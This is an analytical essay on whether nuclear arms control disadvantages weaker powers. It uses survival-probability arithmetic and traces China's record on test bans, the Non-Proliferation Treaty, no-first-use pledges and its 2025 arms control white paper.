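| Limit | Weaker side's missiles | Stronger side's missiles | Weaker side's survivors, on average | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a freeze | 20 | 2,000 | 2 | 88% |
| Both sides cut by half | 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Both sides cut by 90 per cent | 2 | 200 | 0.2 | 19% |
| Ceiling of 200, weaker side does not build | 20 | 200 | 2 | 88% |
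| Ceiling of 200, weaker side doubles its force | 40 | 200 | 4 | 99% |
| Ceiling of 200, weaker side builds to the limit | 200 | 200 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The 90 per cent cut and the common ceiling both leave the stronger side with 200 missiles. Under the cut, the weaker side has two missiles and about a one in five chance of being able to retaliate. Under the ceiling, it keeps all 20, and if it doubles its force it can be almost sure of retaliating. The complaint that limits preserve a disadvantage is therefore right about freezes and proportional cuts but wrong about a low common ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,500, the stronger side would give up only a quarter of its missiles. The weaker side could stay at 20, outnumbered 75 to 1, or spend heavily to reach a level it had never wanted.

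A low ceiling would require deep cuts by the stronger side. Savelyev (2020), in *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, used an estimate of 320 Chinese warheads to calculate that the United States and Russia would have to cut their deployed strategic warheads by 65 to 75 per cent, or their whole stockpiles by at least 90 per cent, to come down to China's level. Fu Cong, then in charge of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, could therefore offer to join talks "the next day" if the Americans made such cuts, adding that he knew they would not. Thakur thought three-way talks could end only with China accepting far fewer warheads than the others or with the others allowing it to reach parity. A common ceiling at any level would allow China to reach parity.

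Not every common ceiling would favour China. Savelyev mentions proposals for one that would cover only intermediate-range missiles launched from the ground or the air. According to Thakur, about 95 per cent of China's missiles fall within the ranges that the 1987 INF Treaty banned for American and Russian ground-launched missiles. China is stronger in that class, so it would have to make the cuts.

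Equal numbers also give a force some of the protection that a small force gets from hiding. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a state that needs 100 missiles left after an attack, when each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to push it below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. The attacker needs about one missile per target in the first case, two in the second and three in the third, so a disarming strike becomes disproportionately harder as the force grows.

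Schelling argued that a low limit can make a surprise attack easier, even when it is the same for both sides. By the same reasoning, a state with 20 missiles should want the right to build 200. Suppose it builds them, and its rival also has 200 missiles, each with one warhead, and knows where every target is. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, an all-out attack still leaves about 100 missiles. This protection depends on the treaty counting warheads. If the rival could put five warheads on each of its 200 missiles, it could aim five at every target and leave about six.

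A fall from 88 to 65 per cent may do little harm. Wu finds that the United States and the Soviet Union began to believe in Chinese retaliation in the mid-1970s, when China had about 25 DF-3 missiles that took four hours to prepare for launch. In a later article, *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020), he modelled a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. He concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. By that standard, a force cut in half would still deter. The absence of an attack since the 1970s is weak evidence for the standard, since the superpowers may not have wanted to attack after 1969 anyway. A modest proportional cut does more harm when the stronger side is also getting better at finding or intercepting the missiles that remain.

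### The cost of inspection

A state that agrees to a limit has to let others check its compliance. Under the Soviet–American agreements of the 1970s, each side counted the other's launchers by satellite and promised not to hide its own. Under START I, signed in 1991, they exchanged the coordinates of every missile silo and admitted inspectors. Savelyev expects the United States to demand the same of China. China would have to list its weapons and their locations, report each redeployment, and let foreigners into the underground Great Wall.

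Suppose that disclosure lowers each missile's chance of survival from 10 to 2 per cent. The chance that any of the 20 survives drops to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent, even though the treaty removes no missiles. Halving the force instead would lower that chance by less. If the stronger side accepts the same rules and its missiles become just as easy to destroy, it still has an average of 40 left out of 2,000. The superpowers could risk telling each other where their silos were because they had so many weapons, some of them at sea.

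A fall from 10 to 2 per cent is a guess, but Wu's account of how China operated its missiles makes a large fall plausible. In peacetime, crews kept mobile missiles in garrisons or tunnels and planned to scatter them once they had warning of an attack. A DF-21, a medium-range missile, travelled with six service vehicles and could launch only from sites that crews had surveyed beforehand. An enemy who knew the garrisons could attack without warning and hit the missiles before they scattered. One who knew all the launch sites could destroy those instead, leaving the surviving missiles nowhere to launch from. The losses would also be correlated, so even 33 per cent may be too high.

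There is some evidence that hiding works. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu cites a finding of no proof that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. But he warns against applying this to China, because American intelligence watches Chinese nuclear forces far more closely in peacetime than it watched Iraq's missiles.

Savelyev thinks a treaty would push China into the build-up its sponsors want to prevent. Once its rivals knew where its forces were, China would need many more mobile missiles and submarines to be sure of retaliating. Building these takes longer than negotiating a treaty, so China would be exposed for some years. It could defend its bases against missiles, at great expense, or fire on warning of an attack. Firing on warning would mean keeping warheads on missiles at all times, and American submarines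 might be close enough for their missiles to arrive before the warning did. He concludes that China would "certainly" have to depart from no first use.

Savelyev's argument goes too far. His reasoning about vulnerability is sound if inspections are as thorough as those under START I, but a mobile missile can move after the inspectors leave, and negotiators could delay reports of its position or have them give only its region. Even a state with vulnerable missiles need not plan to use them first, since China kept its no-first-use pledge for decades with missiles that a first strike might have destroyed.

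The difficulty is not peculiar to China. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain the scarcity of arms control agreements by a conflict between transparency and security. In their model, one state could build new weapons and another watches it. Without inspectors, the first state will keep a promise not to build if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of an attempt to build the weapons, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by having a deal, G is what the first state would gain from being newly armed, and δ is the weight it gives to the future. The left side is the largest reward the first state could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is what it can expect to gain by cheating.

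Inspectors raise the level of openness, τ, which makes a state's promise to limit its arms easier to believe. However, they may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting. If this improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war too much, it will break the deal to exploit what it has learned. If any inspection good enough to catch cheating also reveals that much, no level of openness makes a deal possible.

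Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in very different cases. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after 1991 even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. War on the Rocks, a defence website, has applied the same reasoning to checks on AI development.

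The warship example suggests that China could avoid this problem by limiting only what outsiders can already count, such as silos. But such a treaty would not limit mobile missiles, which are what the other side would worry about.

Inspection also matters more when the limit is lower. Hiding 50 missiles adds 2.5 per cent to a permitted force of 2,000, but 25 per cent to one of 200. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that cheating has greater consequences when there are few arms. So a low common ceiling is numerically the fairest limit for a weaker state, but it is also the one for which rivals would insist on the most intrusive inspections.

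Schelling thought that some secrecy might be good for both sides. For example, two rivals could agree not to use certain kinds of surveillance, so that each could hide missiles on its railways and neither would fear a surprise attack. The Chinese government's current position is less reciprocal. China's State Council Information Office (2025) says in its November white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security.

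### Threats that a limit on missiles leaves out

A limit on missile numbers does not restrict missile defences. In the earlier example, each of 20 missiles has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the attacker builds interceptors that stop half of the missiles fired back, each missile has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and reaching its target. The chance that at least one gets through is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, almost the same as if the force had been halved. If the interceptors stop four missiles in five, the chance is 33 per cent, the same as after disclosure.

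Even a small number of these interceptors can seriously threaten a small power's ability to retaliate. A large power's full attack of 2,000 missiles would overwhelm them, but a small power hit by a first strike would have only two missiles left on average.

Without a treaty, the weaker side can build more missiles. It would need about 41 to get back to 88 per cent against the weaker defence, and more than 100 against the stronger one. A freeze at 20 stops it from doing this but lets the other side add interceptors. This is the best reason for a state that believes in small numbers to refuse a freeze, because it may be content with 20 missiles today and still want to be free to build 100 later.

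The Chinese experts whose writings Cunningham and Fravel studied considered American missile defence the most serious threat to China's deterrent. They accepted that the United States wanted protection from long-range missiles, but did not believe that North Korea was the only East Asian country it had in mind. They also worried about American radars that could tell real warheads from decoys, since decoys are one of the cheaper ways to get past interceptors. Some feared that even an ineffective defence could start an arms race if people believed it worked. The Chinese government's 2025 white paper also lists missile defence among the technologies changing the balance between offence and defence.

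Wu points out that hidden Chinese missiles make American leaders unsure that a first strike would succeed, while American interceptors make Chinese leaders unsure that they could retaliate. He can estimate how much uncertainty was enough to deter before missile defences existed, but thinks neither government knows how much is enough now. In 2013, he saw poor prospects for stability because the United States would not accept any limits on its defences.

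A limit on nuclear missiles also does not address the threat from precise conventional weapons. Most of the experts in Cunningham and Fravel's study did not think that the American programme for rapid long-range conventional strikes made a disarming attack possible, because the attacker would still have to find China's missiles. A minority worried that American leaders might be more willing to gamble on a non-nuclear attack. A treaty that required China to reveal where its missiles were would remove the main obstacle that the majority were counting on. Limits, inspection and new weapons can therefore do far more harm to a small force in combination than the modest harm each can do alone.

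An attacker can also target the systems that command the missiles instead of the missiles themselves. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn of non-nuclear threats to nuclear command and communications as well as to the weapons. If, in the example, an order to retaliate has only an even chance of reaching the surviving crews, the 88 per cent falls to 44 per cent, and extra missiles cannot raise it above 50. A higher ceiling would therefore help little. The weaker side would need better communications or an agreement not to attack them.

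A ban on nuclear tests applies to every state, but one that has already tested many designs keeps what it has learned, while a late starter gives up tests that might have taught it more. The Chinese government maintains in its white paper that China has conducted the fewest tests of all the nuclear-weapon states, and presents this as a sign of restraint. Having tested so little is also a reason why a ban would disadvantage China more than the United States. Schelling observed in 1960 that any across-the-board prohibition distributes its advantages somewhat arbitrarily, and thought this might be part of its appeal, since neither side had chosen who would benefit.

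A test ban may protect the weaker side in one respect. Schelling suggested that if neither side could test large weapons, neither could confidently predict how its missiles would perform against hardened underground sites, so each would be less tempted to strike first. This protection is smaller if the stronger side did the relevant tests before the ban.

### When limits on the stronger side help the weaker

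So far the attacker has had plenty of weapons, but a cut that leaves it with too few to hit every target can protect the weaker side well, even if the weaker side builds nothing more. Suppose the weaker side hides its 20 missiles among 600 identical shelters, and each attacking warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the shelter it targets. With 2,000 warheads, the attacker can fire three at every shelter. Each missile then has a 0.8 per cent chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is about 15 per cent. With 200 warheads, the attacker can hit only a third of the shelters, and about 15 of the 20 missiles survive.

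China's new silo fields may make a limit on American warheads more useful to China than it was when the country relied on a handful of hidden missiles. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, reports an American intelligence claim that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all of them. China may simply intend to fill the rest, but in the meantime the empty silos would use up American warheads too.

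A limit can also help the weaker side by removing the weapons that threaten it. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, argues that China benefited from American–Russian arms control without having to contribute. The INF Treaty kept American ground-launched intermediate-range missiles out of Asia but did not bind China. After the treaty ended in 2019, the United States was free to develop such missiles and place them in Japan, Guam, South Korea or northern Australia, within reach of China's interior. Thakur doubted that many allies would accept them. Zhao thinks China is partly responsible for the treaty's end. Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty restricted it and not China, and if China had addressed this complaint, Russia would have had one less reason to develop the missile that led the United States to withdraw.

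This is the best answer to the claim that arms control only serves the strong. But China gained from a treaty that limited others and left it free, so its experience shows that a weaker power can benefit from limits on stronger ones, not that it would benefit from joining them. Zhao argues that China should join because the larger powers will eventually stop accepting limits that don't apply to China.

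Who benefits from a freeze depends on what each side would have built without it. If the stronger side is about to add 1,000 missiles and the weaker side ten, a freeze keeps the ratio from getting worse for the weaker side. If the weaker side is growing faster, the freeze stops it from catching up. China has been the weaker but faster-growing side since about 2020.

The stronger side's aims also matter. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined whether the United States should try to keep the ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force, a policy called damage limitation. A government with that aim could agree to lower numbers and spend the savings on sensors and interceptors. This is why Chinese experts have asked American officials whether they accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country can always retaliate against the other. If the United States accepted it and limited its defences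 to match, a cut in its missiles would reassure China much more.

China's arsenal is also now larger than the one in the example. If each of 600 warheads had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack, 60 would survive on average, and halving the arsenal would still leave 30. If full disclosure lowered that chance to 2 per cent, 12 of the 600 would survive. These averages leave out interceptors and the danger that one attack on a silo field or a command post could disable many weapons at once. Still, a proportional cut or an inspection that might have disarmed China in the 1990s would be much less likely to do so now.

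## Which arms control agreements did China reject, and which did it accept?

China has never agreed to a limit on how many nuclear weapons it can have. From 1963 until the early 1980s, it turned down nearly every other nuclear agreement. In 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had refused to join for 24 years, and in 1996 it signed a ban on nuclear tests that probably put it at a greater disadvantage than any other nuclear power.

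### The partial test ban

American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Moscow test ban treaty on 25 July 1963. Six days later, China called it a big fraud, as it would again in 1964. China proposed instead that every country renounce the use, trade, manufacture, testing and stockpiling of nuclear weapons, destroy the ones it had, and close the institutes that developed them, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. The China scholar Oskar Weggel (1982), who traces two decades of Chinese disarmament proposals in *Von Maximalforderungen zum Gradualismus*, counts this as the first systematic one.

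The government also proposed four first steps. States would close all their military bases abroad. They would set up nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and an Asian and Pacific area that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. They would stop trading nuclear weapons and the technical data needed to make them, and they would end all tests, including the underground tests that the Moscow treaty allowed. Zhou Enlai proposed a conference on the plan in a letter to the world's heads of government, dated 2 August and printed in Peking Review (1963).

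Taken literally, the plan would have ended China's own weapons programme more than a year before its first test. This was unlikely, since the United States was not going to close its bases in Japan and Germany. Weggel points out that China's 1964 test contradicted the total ban it was demanding. He also thinks Chinese leaders may have known that an all-or-nothing position would block any practical result, in which case the position was more propaganda than foreign policy.

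China's suspicion of the treaty's purpose was better founded than its counter-proposal. In August 1963 Peking Radio called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot", and the State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. But Nancy Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, writes that keeping the bomb from China was among the earliest aims of American–Soviet arms control. The Kennedy administration was worried enough to consider a preventive attack. Khrushchev did not want to join in against China, so "collusion" was too strong a word, but the Americans certainly wanted to stop the Chinese programme.

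In June 1966 China turned down a chance at a mutual promise of no first use with the United States, which it had been asking for. The *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, reported that an American ambassador had asked whether China would consider such a promise in connection with the Moscow treaty. According to NZPA's *Limited Test Ban*, the newspaper called this a fraud to lure China into the treaty, and China ruled out joining under any circumstances. In return for the American promise, China would have had to stop testing in the atmosphere, and it was then a year away from exploding its first hydrogen bomb. Chinese leaders evidently valued the tests more than a promise they could not enforce.

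### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT agreements

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them. It recognises the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and requires them only to negotiate towards disarmament. China was one of the five, but according to Gallagher it refused to sign because having two classes of member discriminated against developing countries.

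Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. According to Weggel, the diplomat Qiao Guanhua used one of Beijing's first speeches there, that November, to dismiss the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as bungled half-measures. Qiao argued that disarmament had to distinguish between countries that made threats and those under threat, so the superpowers had to take the first steps. He also rejected a Soviet plan for a world disarmament conference, which he expected to become a permanent club for endless talk.

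China refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though the treaty put no limit on Chinese warheads and would have stopped any of China's neighbours that joined from building their own. Fear of being locked into a weaker nuclear position therefore does not explain the refusal, since a government interested only in relative strength would have signed. By refusing, China gave up a privileged place in a system that Washington and Moscow had designed, but gained standing among the countries that the system left out.

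China's complaints about the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) were much closer to the concerns of a small nuclear power. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the two superpowers' missile launchers for five years. Chinese commentators objected that it did not limit the quality of the missiles, the number of warheads each one carried or long-range bombers. They made similar objections to the second agreement, signed in 1979, arguing that its ceiling was higher than what the two sides already had and that it left them free to develop new missiles and improve their accuracy. These objections were sensible, because accurate missiles with several warheads each posed the greatest danger to a few Chinese missiles in caves and silos.

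China was less consistent about nuclear testing. In 1963 it demanded an end to all nuclear tests as a first step. By 1974 it had its own testing programme to protect, and Weggel records that it opposed superpower proposals to begin arms control with such a ban.

### The conditions of 1978 and 1982

China used the United Nations General Assembly's special sessions on disarmament in 1978 and 1982 to set out its conditions for joining in. At the first, its delegation tried to rewrite the opening of the final declaration to blame the danger of war on the superpowers, which were "energetically expanding their arms" (United Nations, *Amendments to section II (Declaration) of the draft Final Document*, 1978). Peking Review (1978) ran foreign minister Huang Hua's speech under the headline "Superpower Disarmament Fraud Exposed", and soon afterwards carried an article called "Who Should Disarm First?"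 China answered that question most fully in a programme it submitted to the UN Disarmament Commission in May 1979. The superpowers would disarm first, and the smaller nuclear powers would follow after a suitable interval. China put no figure on the cuts, and it rejected the principle of "equal security", under which all states would disarm together.

Huang gave a figure in a speech on 11 June 1982, recorded in the United Nations' *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982). That morning Charles Haughey, the Irish prime minister, had asked the nuclear powers to freeze their warheads and delivery vehicles for two years. Huang distrusted freezes because, he argued, a party that gains the upper hand in an arms race "would seek to freeze the status quo ...", while the party behind would try to catch up. He was talking about the Soviet Union and the United States, one of which was calling for a freeze and the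 other for cuts, but his description fitted China's position better than either superpower's.

Huang also rejected equal cuts, asking whether stronger countries should reduce their weapons to make weaker ones safe, or everyone should cut equally and at once. China proposed that the two superpowers stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons and reduce every type by 50 per cent. China would then join all the other nuclear states in stopping the same activities and reducing further. Gallagher calls this the "three stops and one reduction" proposal. Huang asked for strict international verification, with sanctions for violators, but China would not have had to admit inspectors until the superpowers had halved their forces.

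Huang was not asking for parity, since his terms would have had China make reductions while still hugely outnumbered after such a cut. On the 1985 figures in the table of arsenals above, half the American stockpile was about 53 times the size of China's, and half the Soviet one was about 87 times.

He may not have expected anyone to accept the offer. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, predicted that China would use disarmament to set itself apart from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World. It also reported that China worried Washington might accommodate Moscow in a new agreement, which gave China a reason to dislike superpower arms control that had little to do with its own arsenal.

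### Did China move the goalposts?

The terms changed several times afterwards.

| When | What the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) had to do first | What China would then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Disarm first, with no figure given | Follow after a suitable interval |
| 1982 | Stop testing, improving and making nuclear weapons, and halve every type | Stop the same activities and make agreed reductions |
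| Late Cold War | Make drastic cuts, since half would not be enough | Take "corresponding measures" |
| 2020 | Come down to China's level | Join talks |
| 2025 | Make further "drastic and substantive" cuts that are binding and verifiable | Join talks "when conditions are ripe" |

The third row comes from a report, held by the legal database vLex, of a debate in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. China told the committee that even if the two powers halved their arsenals, they could still destroy the world several times over. So China was already starting to treat a 50 per cent cut as too small while the Soviet Union still existed.

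Critics can make a strong case from these dates. Between 1985 and 2005 the American stockpile fell by 64 per cent and the Soviet, later Russian, stockpile by 82 per cent. Both cuts went well past the figure China named in 1982, yet China neither began to reduce its own weapons nor called for a conference to agree on the scale of reductions. By 2020 China's head of arms control was asking for something he acknowledged would not happen. The condition China set in 2025 has no number, so it can never bind China.

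China's defenders can point out that in 1982 Huang asked the two powers to stop improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons as well as to reduce them, and that the United States and Russia have kept replacing their weapons with better ones. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences, and the Bush administration called for new and more usable nuclear weapons. Huang had also promised that China would act together with all the other nuclear states, and Britain and France never joined a reduction agreement. Gallagher nevertheless concludes that by 1996 the two powers had "essentially met" the criteria, and that China responded by giving up nuclear tests.

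Her account makes China's record look better than the critics allow, because China carried out one of the steps it had promised, though not the reduction. The 50 per cent figure was also a poor measure of what worried China. After the cuts, both powers still had enough warheads to target China's few missiles, and American accuracy and missile defence were meanwhile improving. This explains why Chinese officials found the old condition inadequate once the other side had met it, but not why they never replaced it with a condition about accuracy or interceptors that another government could try to meet.

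### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China's attitude to the treaty softened in stages. In the early 1980s it adopted a policy of not advocating, encouraging or engaging in the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1984 it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its export companies were less careful, and sold nuclear power plants to Pakistan, small research reactors to Iran and heavy water to India. American sanctions gradually made such deals less attractive.

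China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The United States had made membership a condition for putting a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement fully into effect, and the Chinese nuclear industry wanted the technology. Gallagher doubts that this would have been enough without the changes in American and Soviet policy. In 1985 the two powers declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and to cut their long-range ones in 1991. President Bush also withdrew American nuclear weapons from South Korea and from ships in the Pacific that year. These changes looked to Chinese leaders like a move towards their own view that nuclear weapons were only good for retaliation.

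By then, many developing countries had signed the treaty, including Egypt, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, so it was hard for China to keep refusing it on their behalf. China had also come to see the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to India, as a danger to itself.

When China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, the treaty still divided countries into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, as it had in 1968. China now accepted that division and joined as a nuclear-weapon state. It accepted no ceiling on its arsenal and gave up no weapons, so its accession is weak evidence that a country in its position would accept a limit on itself.

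### The comprehensive test ban

The test ban did constrain China. Gallagher counts 46 Chinese nuclear tests by 1996, compared with 1,030 by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, 210 by France and 45 by Britain. Britain had carried out one fewer test than China, which claimed to have tested least, but Britain also received American test data. American weapons designers had about 22 times as many test results to draw on as Chinese designers, and a ban would make that gap permanent.

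For a while China could support a nuclear test ban without having to stop testing. After the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suspended tests in 1985, China gave up atmospheric testing and joined expert discussions about how to verify a ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed negotiations, so nobody asked China to do more. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests and told the next administration to seek a worldwide ban by 1996.

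This came while China was in the middle of a series of underground tests. It wanted to replace liquid-fuelled missiles in silos with solid-fuelled ones on vehicles, which needed smaller warheads with more explosive power per kilogram. It also wanted safer warheads and was considering missiles that could carry several warheads each. The ban thus threatened work that would make China's retaliation more certain.

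Formal negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. China wanted the nuclear powers to promise no first use and the treaty to exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for large engineering works. It proposed giving the international monitoring system its own satellites, since most countries had none. It also sought tight rules on inspections because it feared that the stronger powers would use inspections for spying.

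Alastair Iain Johnston, the political scientist who had reported the Chinese interest in limited deterrence, treated the talks as a test of whether Chinese officials had come to believe in arms control or were taking part for appearances. He found that China had developed a community of arms control experts with ties to the foreign groups that had influenced Gorbachev. He still judged, in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, that Chinese preferences on arms control were more or less fixed. He predicted, based on evidence up to the autumn of 1995, that China would cooperate enough to look good but would not commit in 1996 to a ban that held back its weapons.

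China proved him wrong in the last year of the talks, when it dropped its demands for a no-first-use promise and for the exemption, and compromised on inspections. It also agreed that a state could request an inspection based on its own intelligence, for instance from satellites, which favoured the few countries that had them. China and others insisted that the treaty take effect only after 44 listed countries, including India, Pakistan and Israel, had ratified it. On 30 July 1996 China announced that it was suspending tests immediately. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, and when it opened for signature two weeks later, China signed straight after the host country, the United States, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

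#### Why did China sign?

Reputation is the most obvious explanation for China's signing of the test ban, and the government partly offered it itself. Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing* summarises the announcement of 30 July, in which the government presented the suspension as a response to the demands of many non-nuclear countries. Testing during the talks had hurt China politically. It had presented itself for thirty years as the champion of the countries without nuclear weapons, and an end to testing had always been among their main demands. But India was also a champion of those countries and refused to sign, so reputation made refusal harder but not impossible.

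A second possibility is that China had finished the warheads it needed. In the same announcement, the government said China had built a lean and effective force for self-defence. Gallagher reports that officials had concluded that deterrence did not require more tests. China also kept testing until the day before the announcement, as would be expected if it were trying to complete its designs before a deadline. In the summer of 1999 it successfully tested the DF-31, a new solid-fuelled missile launched from a vehicle, so it presumably had a warhead that would fit.

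But experts from China's weapons laboratory and army believed that the test ban had cut short a planned series of tests and hurt China more than the other four nuclear powers. They thought it would stop, or at least slow, the development of new warheads, including ones light enough for several to fit on one missile. China also had less money and weaker computers for checking that old warheads still worked. Manning, Montaperto and Roberts (2000), in *China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control*, found that China had long been able to put several warheads on its existing intercontinental missile, the large DF-5. They could not determine from public information whether it could do the same with the DF-31 and the planned DF-41 without more tests, which was hotly debated.

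The third explanation is that Chinese officials learned to value arms control as their American and Russian counterparts did. Gallagher rejects this and thinks they signed the treaty because they believed the world was coming to share their ideas about small arsenals and cooperation. They hoped to work with American laboratories on keeping old warheads reliable, and they expected international pressure to make India sign. But the US Congress blocked the cooperation, India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the US Senate voted against ratifying the treaty in 1999.

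Concern for its reputation and adequate warhead designs together explain why China signed the test ban better than either does alone. Once China had warheads that were good enough for retaliation, further tests were no longer worth the political damage. It is harder to judge whether Chinese officials had also changed their minds about arms control in general. If they had, one would expect them to have signed further limits on their nuclear force, and they have not. But the events of 1998 to 2002 might have discouraged even officials who had sincerely changed their minds.

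The test ban froze China's disadvantage in knowledge of warhead design, but not in numbers. China could still build as many copies as it liked of the warheads it had already tested, so it could respond to American missile defences by adding warheads, which a cap would have prevented. The ban also made it harder for the United States to develop new designs. China's signature therefore shows that it would accept lasting inferiority in one respect when it had enough for its purpose and could still expand in others.

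China has not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but has promised to do so once the United States does. The Chinese government says it has kept its moratorium on nuclear tests. China has also built monitoring stations for the treaty's verification system. The most recent, near Kunming, detects low-frequency sound, and the treaty's organisation certified it in August 2025.

Inspections themselves do not seem to be the obstacle to wider agreements. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons for everybody, and accepts inspections under it, though these do not reveal where its missiles are. According to the 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, the country had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian factories, and has received more than any other member.

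### Promises in place of numbers

While negotiating over nuclear tests, China also pressed for an agreement it had wanted since 1964, on mutual no first use. In January 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the other four recognised nuclear powers. Only Russia agreed to even part of what China wanted. Later that year the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim their long-range missiles at each other. Russia had withdrawn its general no-first-use pledge only the year before, so its promise to China was an exception to its new policy.

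In June 1998 the United States agreed with China not to target nuclear weapons at each other, but it did not accept China's proposal for a mutual no-first-use pledge. In May 2000 all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared that their weapons were not targeted at any state. Outsiders cannot verify such promises, and missile crews can enter new targets quickly. In July 2024 China revived its no-first-use proposal in a paper for a meeting of the treaty's members, this time saying that it would accept a joint political statement if a no-first-use treaty was not possible.

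A treaty on no first use would require little of China, which has already made that pledge. The United States would have to give up its long-held option of using nuclear weapons first to protect its allies from a conventional attack. Like the American proposals that China objects to, China's proposal would therefore require the least of the country making it. Gallagher reports that American officials regarded such pledges as propaganda, popular but completely unreliable, because a government can change its intentions much faster than its forces. If China believed an American pledge, however, it would benefit more than from a large cut in American warheads, because the pledge would remove the threat of a first strike, which the warheads left after a cut could still carry out.

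China separately and unconditionally promises never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them or against nuclear-free zones. It repeated this promise in April 1995, when it also undertook to help such countries if anyone attacked them with nuclear weapons. In 2024 it called for negotiations on a treaty that would bind all five powers to the same rule. It has ratified protocols that apply the promise in Latin America, the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, and has offered to be the first nuclear power to sign one for Southeast Asia. The ratified protocols are legally binding, but they restrict only what China may do with its weapons.

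China's no-first-use pledge covers every country, including the United States. The government made the pledge unconditionally in 1964 and repeats it in the white paper, in the same paragraph as its promise to non-nuclear states. A commentary in Asia Times (2025) confused the two promises and took the wording about non-nuclear states to mean that China had effectively excluded the United States from its no-first-use policy.

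### The terms of November 2025

China has published three white papers on arms control, in 1995, 2005 and 2025. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"* points out that the latest is China's first statement of nuclear policy since the growth of its arsenal became public. The tone has hardened over thirty years. In the 1995 paper, excerpted by the Nautilus Institute (1995), the government called arms control an effective way to reduce the danger of war and said China needed a peaceful environment. The 2025 paper opens with a chapter on "grim realities", much of it criticism of "a certain country" for withdrawing from treaties and seeking absolute superiority.

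The Chinese government asks all nuclear powers to declare that they do not mean to keep nuclear weapons for ever, and to work towards a treaty that abolishes them. It says the countries with the largest arsenals must first continue to reduce theirs, and that the process should lead to a "downward balance" with undiminished security for all. That phrase could mean a low common limit on arsenals, but the government does not say how low, or whether China would stop building weapons in the meantime.

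China also supports a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Such a treaty would freeze China's stocks far below those of the United States and Russia. However, China insists that only the Conference on Disarmament may negotiate it and that all the key countries must take part. Any member of the conference can block a decision, and it has not produced a treaty since the test ban. China offers no moratorium on production in the meantime. It similarly supported a test ban in the late 1980s, when other countries' refusal meant that it did not have to decide whether to accept one.

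Two other passages in the white paper show how far China is from the kind of agreement the superpowers used to make. The government argues that the nuclear powers' forces and circumstances differ too much for any risk-reduction measures to apply to them all. It also demands that the United States stop developing its Golden Dome missile defence system and stop placing medium-range missiles in Asia, while China continues the improvements to its own force that it announced in 2015. Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025) that the white paper would disappoint people who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but that such openness had never been likely.

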